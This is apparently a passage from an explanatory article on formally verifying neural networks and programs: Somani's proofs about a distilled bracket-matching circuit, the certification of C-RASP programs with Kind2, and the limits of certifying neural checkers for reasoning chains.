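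Somani used this method in three settings. In one, direct verification, the solver works on the network's calculations. This succeeded for a model with about 8,000 parameters, on 128 inputs for each of two tasks. In another, surrogate-mediated verification, the solver works on a simpler network that imitates the original. The original stays unchanged, but the proof is about the imitation. One proposed program for quotation marks matched all the examples, but the solver found an input on which it was wrong.

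Verified distillation changes the network to make a proof possible. Somani started with a model about the size of GPT-2 and removed a rescaling step that complicates proofs. Somani then replaced the part of an attention head that chooses which positions to read with a short program. Further training adjusted only the weights that carry the program's output. The final circuit connects the token vectors to the first feed-forward network, then to the programmed head and the output.

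The solver proved that this circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to its final vector don't alter the choice. The whole check took 67 seconds. Running the circuit on every prompt would have established the first fact, as Somani acknowledges, but not the second, which covers infinitely many changes.

The proof covers neither the original model nor any prompt outside the list, and Somani reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list. The proof also doesn't show that the full model relies on the circuit. Before any replacement, removing the two attention heads first selected for the task left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct, so the model had another way of making most of them.

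Choosing between square and curly closing brackets is almost the same task, but Somani could not isolate a small circuit for it. One candidate circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to find it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. A circuit that was right on every new prompt needed all 144 of the model's attention heads.

Work on larger neural calculations usually aims for weaker guarantees, such as that small changes to an input don't change the answer. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) calculates the worst case of the softmax step exactly and tests the method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The overall guarantee is still loose because it relies on estimates for other parts of the calculation.

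### Certified programs for inputs of any length

Jiang and colleagues verify C-RASP programs instead of trained networks, and their proofs cover texts of every length. They translate the programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and use an existing tool called Kind2 to compare them with a reference program. One of the C-RASP programs checks whether square brackets match. It counts opening and closing brackets, records a violation whenever the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, and accepts if there are no violations and the totals are equal.

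An automatic search proposes a program that fits a set of examples, and Kind2 either proves that it matches the reference or returns an input on which the two differ. The search then adds that input to the examples and continues. It took 21 rounds for matching brackets. The search found a verified program for 15 of 18 simple languages, with 10 to 91 seconds of checking for each. No method can succeed for every C-RASP program, because even whether a program accepts at least one text is undecidable.

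Proving that a program is equivalent to a reference program does not show that the reference program is correct. Jiang and colleagues describe one of their languages as strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program printed for it accepts strings with at least as many b's as a's. Kind2 could prove that another program matches this one without revealing the mistake.

The verified programs also differ greatly from language models. C-RASP can't express parity, let alone track five cups. C-RASP programs can be translated into transformers, but the known translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised transformers. Certifying a C-RASP program therefore doesn't certify a network trained to do the same task.

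### One chain or every input

Checking a written solution to the cups problem with 1,000 instructions takes 1,000 table lookups, which can all run in parallel. Certifying a network that names the final row would require covering about 10^2,079 possible lists of that length. An auditor who only needs to know whether the answers given are right can avoid this by checking each chain as it arrives, or by reading it for signs of misconduct. But if the checker is a neural network, the auditor still has to establish that it is reliable.

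Small steps can make it feasible to certify the network by testing every input. If the network receives only one row, one instruction and the next row, in a fixed format, there are 120³ = 1,728,000 possible inputs. Suppose it is right on all of them, and the hardware always rounds in the same way. An ordinary program can then check a chain of any length by splitting it into steps, sending each to the network and combining the verdicts. Each row left out of the chain multiplies the number of possible inputs by 120, giving about 207 million with two instructions between rows and about 25 billion with three.

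An ordinary program could also do the network's part in the cups example. The same is likely true whenever the rule for a valid step is precise enough to certify a network against. Lean's kernel is one such program. Neural checkers are most useful for reasoning in ordinary language, which has no such rule and far too many possible steps to test exhaustively.
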